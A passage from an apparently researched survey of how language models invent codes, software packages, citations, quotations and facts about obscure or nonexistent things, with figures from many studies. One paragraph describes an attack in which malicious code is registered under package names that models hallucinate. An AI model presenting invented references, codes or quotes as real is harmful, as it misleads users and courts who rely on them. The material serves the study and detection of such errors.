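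Models do not always do badly on dates either. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), a study of expert systems that drew their facts from language models, checked 21 birth and death years against Wikidata and found 20 correct. The material included well-documented subjects such as Shakespeare's *Hamlet*. When two small models were asked about things that do not exist in *PhantomBench* (2026), they invented dates less often than places or meanings. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that models often get dates and names wrong when the subject is obscure and the prompt does not supply the answer.

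*HalluScore* (2026), a set of questions in Arabic, covers models somewhat newer than GPT-4o and reports factual hallucinations in 25% of GPT-5's answers and 33% of Claude Opus's. Where an answer was only partly wrong, the error was most often a number or a named entity. Because this finding is based on error counts rather than rates, it may partly reflect how many numbers and names the answers contained.

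### Codes with no pattern

Identifiers are the clearest example of a specific detail. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue of signs and symptoms, gives ataxia (a loss of coordination) the code HP:0001251. Nothing about the symptom suggests that code, so a model has to learn the pairing.

In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) asked GPT-4 for four kinds of identifier and counted how often each term and identifier appeared in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers. The table gives averages for each kind.

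| What GPT-4 had to supply | Correct | Appearances of the identifier | Appearances of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Phenotype Ontology code for a sign or symptom | 8% | 1 | 22,255 |
| Gene Ontology code for a part of the cell | 33% | 17 | 72,887 |
| Accession number for a protein | 46% | 29 | 19,016 |
| Gene symbol for a protein | 95% | 11,366 | 19,026 |

The terms were common in all four cases, so GPT-4 had almost certainly read about what they refer to. For the three kinds of arbitrary code, accuracy correlated with how often the code appeared in papers (just over 0.3) but hardly with how often the term appeared (0.03 to 0.14).

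The last two rows compare gene symbols with accession numbers, both of which are labels for proteins. Gene symbols are far more common, and they also resemble the names they stand for, as NEFL does for "neurofilament light chain". The comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages, but both fit the definition of a detail, because a model has less to recall when the symbol follows from the name.

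In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) repeated the symptom test with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reached 10% accuracy. About 40% of the terms had never been used to describe a disease in the standard annotation database, and only 0.3% of the answers for those terms were correct. The models were more accurate on codes whose digits began with three zeros. Hier and colleagues suggest this is because of how the models split numbers into tokens. Such codes also leave fewer digits to recall, which might help.

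### Codes that do not exist

A wrong code may belong to something else, or it may be a fabrication that belongs to nothing. Software packages, the ready-made components that programmers import, gave researchers an early chance to count fabrications because public registries list every real package. For *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. The share of packages in the code that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. Together, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

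An attacker can register a package name that a model has invented and put malicious code behind it, so anyone who follows the model's suggestion installs that code. The attack is practical because models repeat the names they invent. When Spracklen and colleagues ran the same prompts ten times, 43% of the invented packages appeared every time. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are now of historical interest.

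A more recent study, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on attaching medical codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. The codes came from SNOMED CT, an international system that assigns a number to every clinical concept. In two settings, the models found the relevant phrases themselves, and in a third the researchers supplied them. The models could not look anything up in any of the settings.

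Between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes that the models output did not exist in the current US release, counting a code each time it appeared. When each distinct code was counted only once, the range was 19.5% to 55.0%. Suppose a model outputs 100 codes, of which 85 are real and 15 are invented. The 85 real ones include only 25 distinct codes, because many patients share conditions such as high blood pressure, while the 15 invented ones rarely repeat and include 12 distinct codes. The first rate is then 15%, and the second is 12 out of 37, or 32%. The first rate is the better estimate of how many entries in a set of records will have invented codes, while the second shows what share of the different codes a model uses are invented.

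The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, calculated from the other digits. In most settings, more than 99% of the invented codes had the wrong check digit. Random strings would pass the check about one time in ten, whereas a real code with a single digit changed would always fail. The invented codes therefore look more like real codes with small errors than random numbers. Simple software can reject almost all of them by running the same check.

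The same software would accept a real code attached to the wrong condition. The table shows the results when the researchers supplied the phrases. The middle column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| | Expected code | Another real code | Nonexistent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

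The middle column needs some caution because Born and colleagues work mostly at Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, and they used its software to help create the expected answers. Some of the other real codes may also be reasonable alternatives, such as a slightly broader term. The last column is more dependable, since anyone can check whether a code is in the release. But some of these codes exist elsewhere, because GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate system for laboratory tests. A few were the right LOINC codes.

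The prompt for this setting required a code for every phrase and gave no way to decline, so the models may have invented some codes to comply. That is unlikely to explain all of the invented codes, because in another setting the prompt told the models to enter nine zeros if they were uncertain, and between 19.5% and 55.0% of the distinct codes were still nonexistent.

Retrieval nearly eliminated nonexistent codes. In a fourth setting, the model picked out phrases, a search index returned the five concepts with the most similar names, and the model chose one, so it no longer had to write a long number from memory. GPT-5.2 then produced no nonexistent codes, and the two Claude models produced one each. But a code that exists can still be wrong, and only 16% to 20% of the models' annotations in this setting matched the expected ones.

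### Frequency and invention

If models invent codes because they have rarely seen the real ones, they should invent more codes for rare concepts. Born and colleagues tested this by counting how often each concept occurred in 100,000 discharge summaries. Models did invent more codes for rarer concepts, but the correlation between frequency and invention was −0.04, so frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation.

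However, discharge summaries are a poor stand-in for training text. They are confidential, so most never reach a public corpus, and doctors name conditions in them without giving the codes. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, which measure the size of red blood cells and how much it varies. These abbreviations are among the most common entries in hospital notes. A model's training text could contain "MCV" many thousands of times but hardly ever include its SNOMED CT code.

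The counts by Do and colleagues support this explanation, since GPT-4's accuracy depended on how common the code was and barely on how common the term was. Their evidence is indirect because they measured correct answers, not inventions, and used published papers in place of the training text, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Born and colleagues also found slightly more inventions for highly specific concepts, with a correlation of only 0.09, and attribute this to the scarcity of those codes in training text. A direct test would count how often each term appears beside its code in public text and compare that with how often models invent a code for it.

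## Invented citations and quotations

A citation is correct only if several exact details all belong to the same work. A reference to a journal article gives the authors, title, year and journal, and often a DOI, the permanent identifier that a publisher registers for the article. If each of these five fields were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole reference would be right only 59% of the time, because the probabilities multiply.

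Errors in the fields of a reference are only approximately independent. A model can probably recall every field of a reference that appeared in hundreds of bibliographies in its training data, but it may get most fields wrong if the reference appeared only twice. Errors therefore cluster in the same references, and more references are entirely correct than multiplying the accuracies of the individual fields would predict.

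### Four kinds of error

Citations and quotations go wrong in four main ways, and each needs a different check.

- The work does not exist. A thorough search finds no publication with the stated title and authors.
- The work exists, but some details are wrong, such as the year or the DOI. Comparing the reference with the publisher's record exposes the error.
- The work exists and the details are right, but it does not support the claim. Nobody can discover this without reading it.
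- The quotation is real, but someone else said it. People often credit Voltaire with the promise to defend to the death another person's right to speak, although Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote the line in a 1906 book about him. A model can pick up this kind of error from its training text.

An invented work can be hard to tell from a real one cited with wrong details. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes "chimeric" references, which combine pieces of real publications into one that does not exist. One survey paper cites Self-Refine, a real paper from 2023, with its correct identifier but with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. The reference looks sound because the identifier leads to a real paper on the right subject.

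A model could easily produce such a mixture, because each field only has to plausibly follow the ones before it. But İlter cautions that a careless author or a faulty reference manager could make some of the same errors.

### References written without a search tool

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested whether GPT-4o invents more references on less familiar topics. In June 2025 they asked it for six literature reviews, each about 2,000 words long with at least 20 citations. The reviews covered major depressive disorder, which has a vast literature; binge eating disorder, which has a smaller one; and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance), which has the smallest. For each condition, GPT-4o wrote a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments.

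The researchers searched for each reference in Google Scholar, several other databases and finally the journal issue itself. They counted a reference as real if a publication closely matched its title and authors. GPT-4o supplied 176 references and invented 35 of them, or 20%.

| Invented references | General review | Specialised review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
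| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |

The low rate for depression fits the idea that models make fewer errors on topics with more training text. The effect of specialisation is less consistent, because the specialised review had a much higher rate for binge eating disorder but a lower one for body dysmorphic disorder. Each rate also comes from a single review, so the contrast between 46% and 17% rests on only two reviews, and running the same prompts again might have given quite different figures.

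The demand for at least 20 citations is a second possible cause. Researchers had run only about a dozen trials of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, so a model could run short of real sources to cite. Without the invented references, GPT-4o's review of those treatments would have had 13. The minimum explains less in the general reviews, since the one on body dysmorphic disorder would still have had 21 references without its ten invented ones. All six prompts set the same minimum, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of a lack of knowledge. GPT-4o also did not always meet the minimum, and gave only 17 references in the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder.

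Of the 141 real references, only 77 (55%) were right in every field. GPT-4o got the authors wrong in 15% of them and the year in 23%, and 38% of the DOIs it gave were wrong. Linardon and colleagues checked eight fields. If errors in those fields were independent, multiplying the eight accuracy rates would give the share of references that were right in every field, which would be only about 10%. The errors were heavily concentrated in the same references, as one would expect if the model had memorized some references well and others poorly.

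GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 of the 35 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A working link is therefore poor evidence that a reference is genuine. Unlike the medical codes in SNOMED CT, a DOI has no check digit that would let software reject most guesses.

More recent models still invent references when they cannot search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found invented references in 10.2% of responses from the best model and 98.4% from the worst. The worst figures are unsurprising because the 26 models included small open-weight ones. Even among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses contained an invented reference, and only 31.8% were correct in every field.

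### Invented references in published papers

Authors remove some of the bad references a model gives them, so the rate in finished papers should be much lower. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured it by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published journal papers.

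Their software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large catalogues of academic work. This matched 95.1% of the references. A small language model then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. The researchers looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

A title that still has no match may be real but obscure, or the software may have garbled it. Some titles had no match even before ChatGPT existed, so Zhao and colleagues use the earlier rate as a baseline and count only the excess as hallucinated. If 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% have none now, the method estimates that 0.4% of current references are hallucinated, but it cannot identify which ones.

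By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The researchers estimate that papers from 2025 in these four collections contain 146,932 non-existent citations, assuming the trend continued through December. They regard this as a lower bound because they looked only for false titles.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet* by researchers at Columbia University. They verified 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found only 4,046 invented ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for the same archive in August 2025 alone.

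Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. The Columbia team compared each reference with the record for its stated identifier and then filtered out doubtful cases, so it may have missed many invented references that had no identifier. The method based on excess can overcount, because it includes anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022. The true number is quite uncertain, but both audits show steep growth. In the Columbia data, the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

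Faulty extraction can mislead an audit even more. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced, but withdrew the figure in a corrected version in November. The software had read the papers as PDFs, run identifiers together with the text after them, and mistaken fragments of tables for references. None of the 939 citations it had flagged was invented. Using the authors' source files instead, İlter found that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented. Zhao and colleagues also extracted some references from PDFs, but subtracting the baseline removes these errors as long as they stayed equally common.

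### Where they cluster and whom they credit

Non-existent citations are most common in the social sciences and computer science. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv subfields between the rate of these citations and signs of AI-assisted writing in abstracts. Rates are also higher among single authors, small teams and less experienced researchers. On the three preprint servers, last authors on papers with non-existent citations had 62% to 73% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, they had 27% fewer.

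Most affected papers contain only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had none rose by 0.1 points. The Columbia audit found only one or two invented references in 91% of affected papers. This looks more like authors accepting a few suggestions without checking them than like models writing whole bibliographies. By contrast, İlter found 11 of 13 invented references in just two papers, but 13 is a small number.

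Invented references also tend to credit scholars who are already prominent. Many name authors who do not exist, but when Zhao and colleagues could link a name to a real researcher, that researcher had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers credited in real references from the same field and month. The mechanism that produces wrong dates could explain this. A name that appears often in the literature on a topic is a probable continuation after a title on that topic, whether or not that person wrote anything like it. Real references in the papers that contained invented ones also leaned towards prominent authors, so the bias isn't confined to inventions.

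Existing checks catch few of these invented citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderation. When they traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85% of the invented citations were still there. They warn that future models will learn these citations from the literature. There is little sign of that so far. The 26 models in the biomedical test rarely reproduced parts of invented citations already in circulation and generally made up different ones.

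### An imaginary precedent

Lawyers cite earlier judgments much as researchers cite papers, and a court may rely on what the cited judgment decided. By October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had recorded 100 suspected or confirmed British cases of AI-invented legal citations.

One recent false citation came from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a challenge to the CPS's decision to continue prosecuting a child. A senior prosecutor's written record of that decision cited a 2024 case called *R v J* three times. Both sides agreed that no such case exists. In a witness statement, the prosecutor called the citation an error and said the intended case was *R v JTB*, which the House of Lords decided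 in 2009.

On that account, the prosecutor meant a real case but gave the wrong name and year. The child's lawyers argued that *R v JTB* did not contain the stated legal principles either, which would make it a real source that does not support the claim. The High Court called the explanation unsatisfactory but held that it did not affect the outcome. The outcome depended on whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, and the judges rejected the criticisms of them.

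The court did not say how *R v J* got into the record, so it is not certain that a language model invented it. It is natural to suspect one because the same service had admitted in July that AI had produced false cases in its submissions to the High Court on an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reports that those submissions contained two fake cases. The parties discovered them before the hearing.

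### References found with a search tool

With web search, models seem to invent few papers but still get many references wrong. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint by Shin and colleagues, who had three models write 270 cardiology reviews using search. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The share with a problem was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

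Only 0.6% of the problems were invented references, which amounts to fewer than one in 500 of all references. In 77% of the problems, the reference gave a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article. A wrong number doesn't establish that a real paper was cited for claims it never made, which is how Yesil Science describes these cases. The intended paper may exist and support the claim, even though the number leads readers to a different one.

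Shin and colleagues had no comparison group without search, so their results do not prove that search turns invented references into wrong ones. Their results contrast sharply with those of the 2026 models that worked without search, which invented a reference in 35.3% of responses, but the models and tasks were different. The error rate did not differ significantly between topics with many publications and topics with few. But the P value was 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is little evidence that rare topics are as safe as common ones.

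The researchers also tested an automatic check in which a language model verifies each reference. In a sample of 270, it caught 60 of the 62 faulty references and wrongly flagged about 1% of the sound ones.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with search still fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. A model can copy an address from its search results but make a mistake while writing it out. When Born and colleagues had models choose medical codes from a list of real ones, nonexistent codes almost disappeared.

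If many more authors take references from language models, the number of invented citations can rise even as the models invent a smaller share of them. Non-existent citations rose most steeply from mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed by making citations easy to generate.

### Quotations

A quotation is difficult to reproduce because every word must match. Models can reproduce famous lines from *Hamlet* because those lines appear many times in the training text. But for a remark from a single interview, a model may have learned roughly what the speaker thinks and generate a sentence that the speaker could have said. Even if that sentence is a fair paraphrase, putting it in quotation marks makes it a fabricated quotation.

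There seems to be no count of invented quotations comparable to the audits of references, partly because no index lists everything that people have said. The closest large study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news, and the EBU treated the accuracy of direct quotes as a separate topic. Its main finding, that the assistants routinely misrepresent news content, covers much more than quotations.

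When the source is available, software can check whether the quoted words are in it, but an exact quotation may still not support the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back up clinical claims with verbatim quotes. Another model then judged whether the quotes supported the claims, counting only claims with at least one quote that passed the word-for-word check. The quotes supported nearly all of these claims for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5-mini by a lenient standard, but 38% of Opus's and 79% of GPT-5-mini's by a strict one.

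Part of that gap comes from claim length. Opus's strict rate was 59% for claims shorter than 25 words and 28% for those of 35 words or more, probably because a longer claim contains more for a quote to cover. GPT-5-mini wrote mostly short claims, but its rate was also 79% for the longest ones, so length does not explain the whole difference.

Invented quotations sometimes come with invented speakers. Techdirt's *'News' Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (2026), by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes articles on a site called News-USA Today. Within two months, the site had quoted five non-existent EFF experts, with names such as Sarah Chen and Javier Morales. After the EFF tried to contact News-USA Today, the site published another article quoting a non-existent executive director, Jared Cohen.

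Each of these quotations attached an invented person to a real organisation, much as a chimeric reference attaches invented authors to a real paper. Richman considers the quotations likely to be AI-generated, but the site did not reply, so this is unconfirmed. A reader could discover that the speaker was invented by checking the EFF's staff list, but that check would not have exposed a fake quotation attributed to a real employee.

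## Topics with little or no training text

GPT-4o invented far fewer references on depression than on two less studied disorders. The usual explanation is sparsity, meaning that the training text contains little or nothing that would answer the question. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "long tail" for rare entities (anything with its own name, such as a person, a festival or a bridge), niche expertise, languages with little text, and historical or cultural facts that seldom appear online.

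Sparsity takes several forms:

- **A rare entity.** Hardly any text mentions a small village museum, so a model has little to draw on for any question about it.
- **A rare fact about a famous entity.** Thousands of pages mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened.
- **A language with little text.** A fact may be common in English and rare in another language. FactNet's three groups of languages were only a weak test of this.
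- **An event after the training data ends.** The model may describe an earlier event instead. In one example from Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, a model that was asked who won the 2022 World Cup described France's 4–2 victory, which was the 2018 final.
- **Something that does not exist.** An imaginary festival has no history for a model to learn.

### Estimating how often a fact appears

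Researchers who have a model's training text can count the documents that may help answer a question. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to label the entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, whether or not they say that Dante was born there. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

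It is important to count how often Dante and Florence appear together. Overall, accuracy also rises with counts of either name alone, but those counts did not predict accuracy among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times. Particular facts about a common name can still be rare. For example, models invented medical codes for routine blood tests.

Few developers publish their training text, but the research institute Ai2 has released Dolma, the corpus it used to train its OLMo models. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, built a searchable index of Dolma's 11 terabytes and looked up the known names of entities from Wikidata. About two-thirds of the entities appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times.

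For other models, researchers need a proxy, and they often use the number of views an entity's Wikipedia page receives. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on questions of graded obscurity. For 78 questions about entities, page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. The number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity had a weaker correlation, 0.50 over a larger set, and added nothing after accounting for page views.

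Proxies for the amount of training text work less well for people. Among 345 computer scientists, citation counts and a related measure of research impact explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models could identify a researcher's field and work. Every model identified Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 citations in Li's data, probably because Dao's name appears in tutorials and documentation for FlashAttention, a widely used method. Models identified researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names and similar citation counts.

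### Accuracy and frequency

Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, on a large set of quiz questions. Its accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant training documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000. The models in the study completed a question-and-answer template that didn't invite them to abstain, so most of their incorrect responses were wrong answers rather than abstentions.

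Two results suggest that models do worse on questions about rare facts because they lack information, not because the questions are harder. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Smaller models that were given a paragraph containing the answer also did better on the rarer questions.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether removing relevant documents lowers accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then deleted every relevant document for 100 questions from each frequency band, about 30% of the corpus, and retrained it. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

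In the study with the World Cup example, Li and colleagues counted false statements instead of correct answers. They asked ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B to introduce about 1,000 entities, divided into ten groups by how often Wikipedia mentions them. GPT-4 split each reply into statements and judged whether they were true. Hallucination rates rose in three steps from the most frequently mentioned group to the least. They were lowest in the most frequently mentioned group, which received over 85% of all mentions.

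All the entities came from the 5,000 most frequently mentioned article titles, so even the tenth group was well documented compared with most of Wikipedia. Errors therefore became more common long before the subjects were obscure, at least in these two models from 2023.

### Wrong answers about facts in the training data

A model can also get a fact wrong after training on it. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained models from scratch on a knowledge graph. This is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data, so the researchers knew what every model had seen and how often.

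The largest model in the study had 1.6 billion parameters. After up to 200 passes through a set of about 6.5 million facts, it still gave a wrong answer about 5% of the time when asked about those facts. Always choosing the most probable token lowered the rate to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the valid answers to questions that had several, such as who wrote a paper. On facts outside the training data, every model had an error rate of at least 50%.

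For a given model size and number of passes, models had higher error rates on the training facts when the dataset was larger, because they had more facts to memorise. They needed at least 20 passes to get close to their lowest error rate, whereas developers usually train on ordinary text for one pass or a few. The singleton bound does not establish whether a model remembers a fact that it saw once, but these results suggest that models often do not. However, the models were small, and web text states many facts repeatedly in different words, which probably helps.

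Whether a model recognises a fact can also depend on which entity comes first. OLMo2-13B agreed that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona. He and colleagues tested this pattern with relations that must hold in both directions, using name counts from Dolma. The table shows the share of true facts that the larger OLMo2-32B confirmed when asked a yes-or-no question. A frequent name appears at least 100,000 times and a rare one fewer than 1,000 times.

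| Relation | Frequent name first, rare name second | Rare name first, frequent name second | Both names frequent, in either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married to | 71% | 45% | 67% |
| Sibling of | 79% | 68% | 78% |
| Twinned with (towns) | 18% | 11% | 23% |
| Borders | 15% | 14% | 67–68% |

He et al. suggest that famous entities are usually the subjects of sentences, and subjects usually come first, so models get more training in going from the famous name to the obscure one. However, every statement in the test was true, so a model that was more likely to answer yes when a sentence began with a famous name would show the same gap, regardless of what it had learned about the marriage.

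### Overshadowing

Sometimes a common fact displaces a rarer one, which *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls knowledge overshadowing. When researchers asked a Qwen model to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning, it answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. "Famous", "researcher" and "machine learning" are all associated with Bengio, and "African" had too little influence to change the answer.

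To measure it, they trained models from scratch on artificial statements in two groups. The statements shared most of their tokens, but each group had its own distinguishing tokens and its own answer. One group appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The researchers then calculated a relative hallucination rate, *R*. This is how often a model gave the common answer to a prompt from the rare group, divided by how often it gave that answer to a prompt from the common group, where it was correct. They found a log-linear relation:

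*R* = *α* log(*P*/*P*₀)

*P* is the ratio between the two groups' frequencies, and *α* and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, raising the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as much to *R* as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. The relation can hold only over a limited range, since a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found relations of the same form for relative prompt length and model size. Overshadowing increased with the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinguishing part, so a model is more likely to overlook a single word such as "African" in a long question. It also increased with model size, although the largest model they tested had only 13 billion parameters. The fitted relations also predicted hallucination rates in models fine-tuned on invented facts, with an average relative error of 8%.

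Overshadowing differs from plain ignorance because the training data contained the rarer fact. That fact need not be very rare, only much rarer than its competitor. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between hallucinations that rely on associations the model has learned and those that don't. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a real association, since the two names often appear together. If it says that an obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it may have no association with her at all.

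To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers stopped information about the subject's name from reaching the rest of the model and measured how much its predictions changed. They called a wrong answer associated if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. They then grouped subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

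| | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most viewed subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of errors on the least viewed subjects and 29% on the most viewed. The exact shares depend on the threshold the researchers chose, and many correct answers would also have fallen below it. Still, lack of knowledge explains errors about obscure subjects much better than it explains errors about famous ones.

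Unassociated and associated errors respond differently to training. Cheang and colleagues trained the model to refuse questions it had got wrong while still answering those it had got right. It then refused 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had produced associated ones. Software that looks for hallucinations in a model's internal activity also detected unassociated errors more reliably. Given one error and one correct answer, it picked out the error 86% to 93% of the time when the error was unassociated, but only 48% to 69% of the time when it was associated. Guessing would give 50%.

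### Familiar names

Research on models' internal workings may explain why a model declines some questions about unknown people and answers others. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a circuit (a group of internal features acting together) that is active by default and leads the model to say it can't answer. Features that respond to known entities suppress this circuit. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects the finding to similar features in a small Google model.

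Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found those features by breaking the model's internal activity into simpler components. Some were active when the model recognised an athlete or a film, and others when it did not. By strengthening these features, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent details about entities it did not. This is good evidence that recognition causally affects whether a model answers.

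If recognising a name suppresses the refusal, hallucinations should be most common for names that appeared in the training text often enough for the model to recognise them, but not enough for it to learn the fact in question. An unfamiliar name leaves the refusal active, and the model has usually learned the right facts about a very well-known one. For example, Li reports that in May 2024 GPT-4o recognised Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university, but invented the titles of its challenges.

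A model can also recognize a subject and still give false information about it. When tested in Arabic for the forum post, the small Google model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and manipulating the recognition features affected that answer as usual.

Li's results for dates are consistent with the prediction. Among the least prominent entities, models identified names and founding or opening years at similar rates, 30% and 26%. Among the most prominent, they identified 73% of names but only 47% of years, so prominence helped much more with names than with dates. Models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of the year questions, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals. But these figures do not show whether the refusal circuit was involved. A stronger test would compare familiar and unfamiliar names for which the requested fact is equally rare, and count how often the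 model abstains.

### Things that do not exist

Like *HalluLens*, *PhantomBench* tests whether models abstain when asked about things that do not exist. It contains 62,411 invented names, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "levamisole dermatitis". Software generated candidates by recombining parts of real names and terms, then discarded any that appeared in the Dolma corpus. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of a sample might exist, but removing those names did not change the findings.

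The benchmark has questions about whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. Another model judges whether each answer is an abstention, and any other answer counts as a hallucination. Across six small models, the hallucination rate was 16% on questions about existence and 33% on questions about meaning. A question about meaning implies that the thing exists, and the models often answered as if it did.

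The table shows how often larger or more recent models invented an answer. "Terms" are technical expressions and "entities" are named things such as events and conferences.

| | Meaning of a term | Date of a term | Meaning of an entity | Date of an entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 6% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 14% | 7% | 24% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 12% | 32% | 38% |
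| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 22% | 38% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37% | 7% | 19% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 42% | 14% | 31% | 14% |

For terms, all six models invented meanings more often than dates. For entities, two of the models did the reverse. One explanation is that a date must be a specific value, while many different definitions would sound plausible. The words in a term can also suggest its meaning, whereas the name of a miners' strike gives no comparable clue to its date. For example, a model can say that levamisole dermatitis is a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole without inventing much beyond the claim that doctors use the term.

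This result does not contradict the high error rates for dates in biographies and direct questions. Those tests concerned real people and things, so a date existed and the model had some reason to answer. In *PhantomBench*, a request for a date seems more likely to make the model detect that it lacks the information.

Larger models were not reliably better. Llama's rate of invented meanings for terms rose from 26% at 8 billion parameters to 51% at 70 billion. Qwen 3 mostly improved up to 14 billion parameters and then got worse at 32 billion. The newer Gemini 3.6 Flash was no better than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Training on specialist text had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma invented answers about medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general version, but a legal version of Mistral invented answers about legal terms 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the general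 version.

The small models that declined most often here also tended to decline more questions about real things. Of the 64 abstentions the researchers read, 17% still contained a false statement about something related.

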